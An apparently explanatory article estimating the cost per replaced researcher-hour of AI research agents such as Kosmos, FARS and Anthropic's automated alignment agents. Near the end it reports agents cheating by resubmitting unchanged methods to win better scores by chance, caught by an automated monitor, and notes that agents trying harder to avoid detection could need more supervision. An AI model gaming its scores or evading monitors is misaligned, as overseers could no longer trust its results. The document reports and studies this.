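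For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the behaviours, with up to eight hours for each idea. At about four ideas per behaviour, they spent at most 34 hours on each. The agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, or 32 agent-hours for a team of five. An agent-hour therefore replaced roughly one human hour on this task, and replacing a human hour cost about $7.50, including processors. If the researchers used only half of their allotted time, replacing an hour of it would have cost $15.

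The comparison favours the agents because they could test and improve their ideas, while the people had to submit theirs untested. Anthropic acknowledges this and sees the result as support for a division of labour in which agents find promising methods and people refine them. The best agent method also came from roughly 150 attempts, so its score is partly luck.

The August agents did better on a production-grade model than the April agents had. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In an automated audit of the ten behaviours, the model trained on that data closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, while the released model closed 72%. Chen and colleagues caution that the audit covers only those ten behaviours, not the model's overall alignment.

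### Kosmos and the six-month claim

Kosmos is an AI research system from Edison Scientific. A scientist gives it a dataset and a broad question. It alternates between data analysis and literature searches for up to 12 hours, then writes three or four reports. Its makers say one run does about six months of a scientist's work.

A Kosmos run cost $200 at launch, which Rodriques and Hinks (2025) called heavily discounted in *Kosmos*. If a run does six months of work, at 174 working hours a month, that would be about 19 cents per researcher-hour. This is the price to the customer, and the company may spend more. Edison Scientific's *Get Edison* lists a $200 monthly subscription with 650 credits. A run takes 200 credits, so a subscriber who uses them all pays about $62 per run, or six cents per researcher-hour. Edison Scientific now lists Kosmos as a legacy product.

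The six-month figure comes from a poll. The company ran Kosmos on questions from seven academic groups and asked the groups how long they would have needed to reach the same findings. Their answers averaged 6.14 months, with a standard deviation of 2.5 months. Many of the academic collaborators were co-authors of the paper, so they weren't independent judges.

Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, also made an estimate from the work in a typical run. They assumed that a person takes 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours to do a data analysis:

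(1,500 papers × 0.25 hours) + (166 analyses × 2 hours) = 707 hours, or 4.1 months

That gives 28 cents an hour. But the formula counts everything Kosmos did, not what a person would need to do to reach the same findings. Reading makes up more than half of the total hours, and few scientists would read 1,500 papers in full for one question.

Each report draws on eight or nine agent runs, so a complete set draws on about 30. If a person read 150 papers and did only 30 analyses, the work would take 98 hours, and Kosmos would cost about $2 per hour replaced. The 98-hour estimate is probably too low because a person would also pursue some dead ends. The gap between 98 and 707 hours shows how much the cost per hour depends on what counts as replaced work.

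Another reason Rodriques and Hinks believe the claim is that Kosmos reproduced three earlier findings by human scientists, each of which originally took about four months. They admit they don't know how much of that time the scientists spent on the finding.

### What errors add to the cost of Kosmos

Scientists checked 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and found 79.4% of them accurate. Accuracy was 85.5% for statements about data analysis and 82.1% for statements about the literature, but only 57.9% for statements that interpreted the evidence, the kind that matters most to a scientist deciding what to study next.

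A full set of reports contains about 75 to 100 claims. At the average error rate, 15 to 21 of them would be wrong, and a user wouldn't know which ones. Mitchener and colleagues say that finding the valuable results takes a lot of time and expertise, and that no automatic method can do it reliably.

If a scientist repeats the 24 to 36 agent runs behind the reports, at two hours each and $50 an hour, checking costs $2,400 to $3,600, at least 12 times the price of the Kosmos run. The run and the checking together cost $3.70 to $5.40 per researcher-hour replaced if Kosmos replaced 707 hours, but $27 to $39 if it replaced 98.

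Some runs also produce nothing useful. Rodriques and Hinks say Kosmos often pursues results that are statistically significant but scientifically unimportant, and they often run it several times on the same question. Because longer runs are more likely to go off course, Rodriques and Hinks expect that a run's value could eventually fall as it gets longer.

*When AI Does Science* (2025) tested three of Kosmos's hypotheses in radiation biology, using random genes as a baseline, and reports that one held up and two failed. One of the failures still had some power to predict patients' outcomes, but so did other sets of genes. Three hypotheses are too few to estimate a success rate, but the result is a reason to budget for checks beyond rerunning the code.

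### Comparing these prices with a researcher's pay

A salary understates what an employer spends on a researcher, and not every paid hour goes to research:

full cost per research hour = (salary + benefits + overheads) ÷ hours spent on research

A hypothetical researcher costs $160,000 a year: $100,000 in salary, $30,000 in benefits and payroll taxes, and $30,000 in office and administrative costs. If the researcher spends 1,600 hours a year on research, each research hour costs $100. If teaching and meetings take up half of those hours, each remaining research hour costs $200.

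Employers can also compare costs without guessing how long a paper would take. Dividing the cost of an AI paper by a researcher's full hourly cost gives the break-even number of hours. The AI paper is cheaper if a person would need more hours than that to match it. The table uses the $26 that Si and colleagues paid, the invented $100 and Anthropic's $150.

| AI paper | Break-even at $26 an hour | At $100 an hour | At $150 an hour |
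|---|---|---|---|
| FARS, any finished paper, $1,120 | 43 hours | 11 hours | 7 hours |
| ScientistTwo, $3,765 | 145 hours | 38 hours | 25 hours |
| FARS, average rating of 6, low estimate, $9,800 | 377 hours | 98 hours | 65 hours |
| FARS, average rating of 6, high estimate, $53,000 | 2,038 hours | 530 hours | 353 hours |

An ordinary FARS paper is almost certainly cheaper than a similar human one, since even the short papers in Si and colleagues' study took 103 hours. Whether a FARS paper that reaches the threshold is also cheaper depends on the wage and on which estimate is right. ScientistTwo's papers look cheaper at most professional wages, even allowing for its head start. The AI costs exclude the time people spend checking, and the human costs exclude computing.

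### Do cheap hours make researchers more effective?

At $4 per agent-hour, the $150 that pays for one human hour would buy 37.5 agent-hours. A laboratory would not necessarily get 37.5 times as much research for its money, so the next table starts from that figure and applies one adjustment at a time. It assumes that an agent-hour can replace one human hour, as it roughly did in the August study. The size of each adjustment is invented, except for the API price.

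| Adjustment | Cost per agent-hour | Useful agent-hours for $150 |
|---|---|---|
| API charges only | $4 | 37.5 |
| One processor per agent, at $4 an hour | $8 | 18.8 |
| One hour of human checking per ten agent-hours | $23 | 6.5 |
| Half of the work duplicates other agents' work | $23 | 3.3 |
| One result in three holds up | $23 | 1.1 |

With these numbers, the advantage almost disappears, but more favourable assumptions would preserve much of it. If every 50 agent-hours needed only one hour of human checking, $150 would buy 2.3 useful hours instead of 1.1. If every result also held up, $150 would buy 6.8 useful hours.

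Processor costs depend on how long each test takes. Chen and colleagues' agents could try about 160 methods per behaviour because each took only half an hour to train. At $4 an hour, training all 160 would cost about $320. If each test took 48 hours on one processor, the same search would cost about $31,000, while the API bill for five agents over two days would be less than $1,000. Chen and colleagues expect slow tests to become a problem in alignment research because some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days.

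When many copies of one model work on the same problem, they often duplicate ideas. In the April study, agents without assigned starting points soon settled on similar ideas. They scored almost three times the human baseline, while agents that each had a different starting point scored more than four times the baseline. In the August study, 98% of the methods for sycophancy used the same basic technique. Starting five agents with five different human ideas widened the search for only about 20 methods and didn't improve the final result.

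Repetition can be useful, since scores in the August study kept rising as the agents refined similar methods. But higher scores didn't always mean better behaviour. For deception, the highest-scoring method did no better in a separate audit than one from the middle of the ranking. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two behaviours, so it's unclear how general this result is.

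Many hours of work can also produce gains that don't carry over to other benchmarks. In a side experiment on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests, three teams of agents each worked to improve a single benchmark score. Together they trained and scored 453 methods. Each team's best method raised the team's target score, but the average change on three other benchmarks was close to zero.

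Cheap ideas can use up expensive human time. Si and colleagues found that before anyone had tried the ideas, reviewers rated the AI-generated ones 5.4 on average and the human ones 4.6. After people had carried them out, the averages fell to 3.4 for the AI ideas and 4.0 for the human ideas. The final difference wasn't statistically significant when each idea counted once, but the AI ideas' scores had clearly fallen more. Testing each AI idea took 94 hours and almost $2,500 in pay.

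The amount of human checking needed varies with the task. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them. In the August study, an automated monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and none of the methods the team reported came from those attempts. Most of the cheating involved resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so agents that tried harder could need much more supervision.

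Agents can save time even when they don't save money. Nine agents completed 800 hours of work in five days, which would take one person 20 weeks at 40 hours a week. A laboratory with a deadline might reasonably pay more per useful hour to get the answer sooner.
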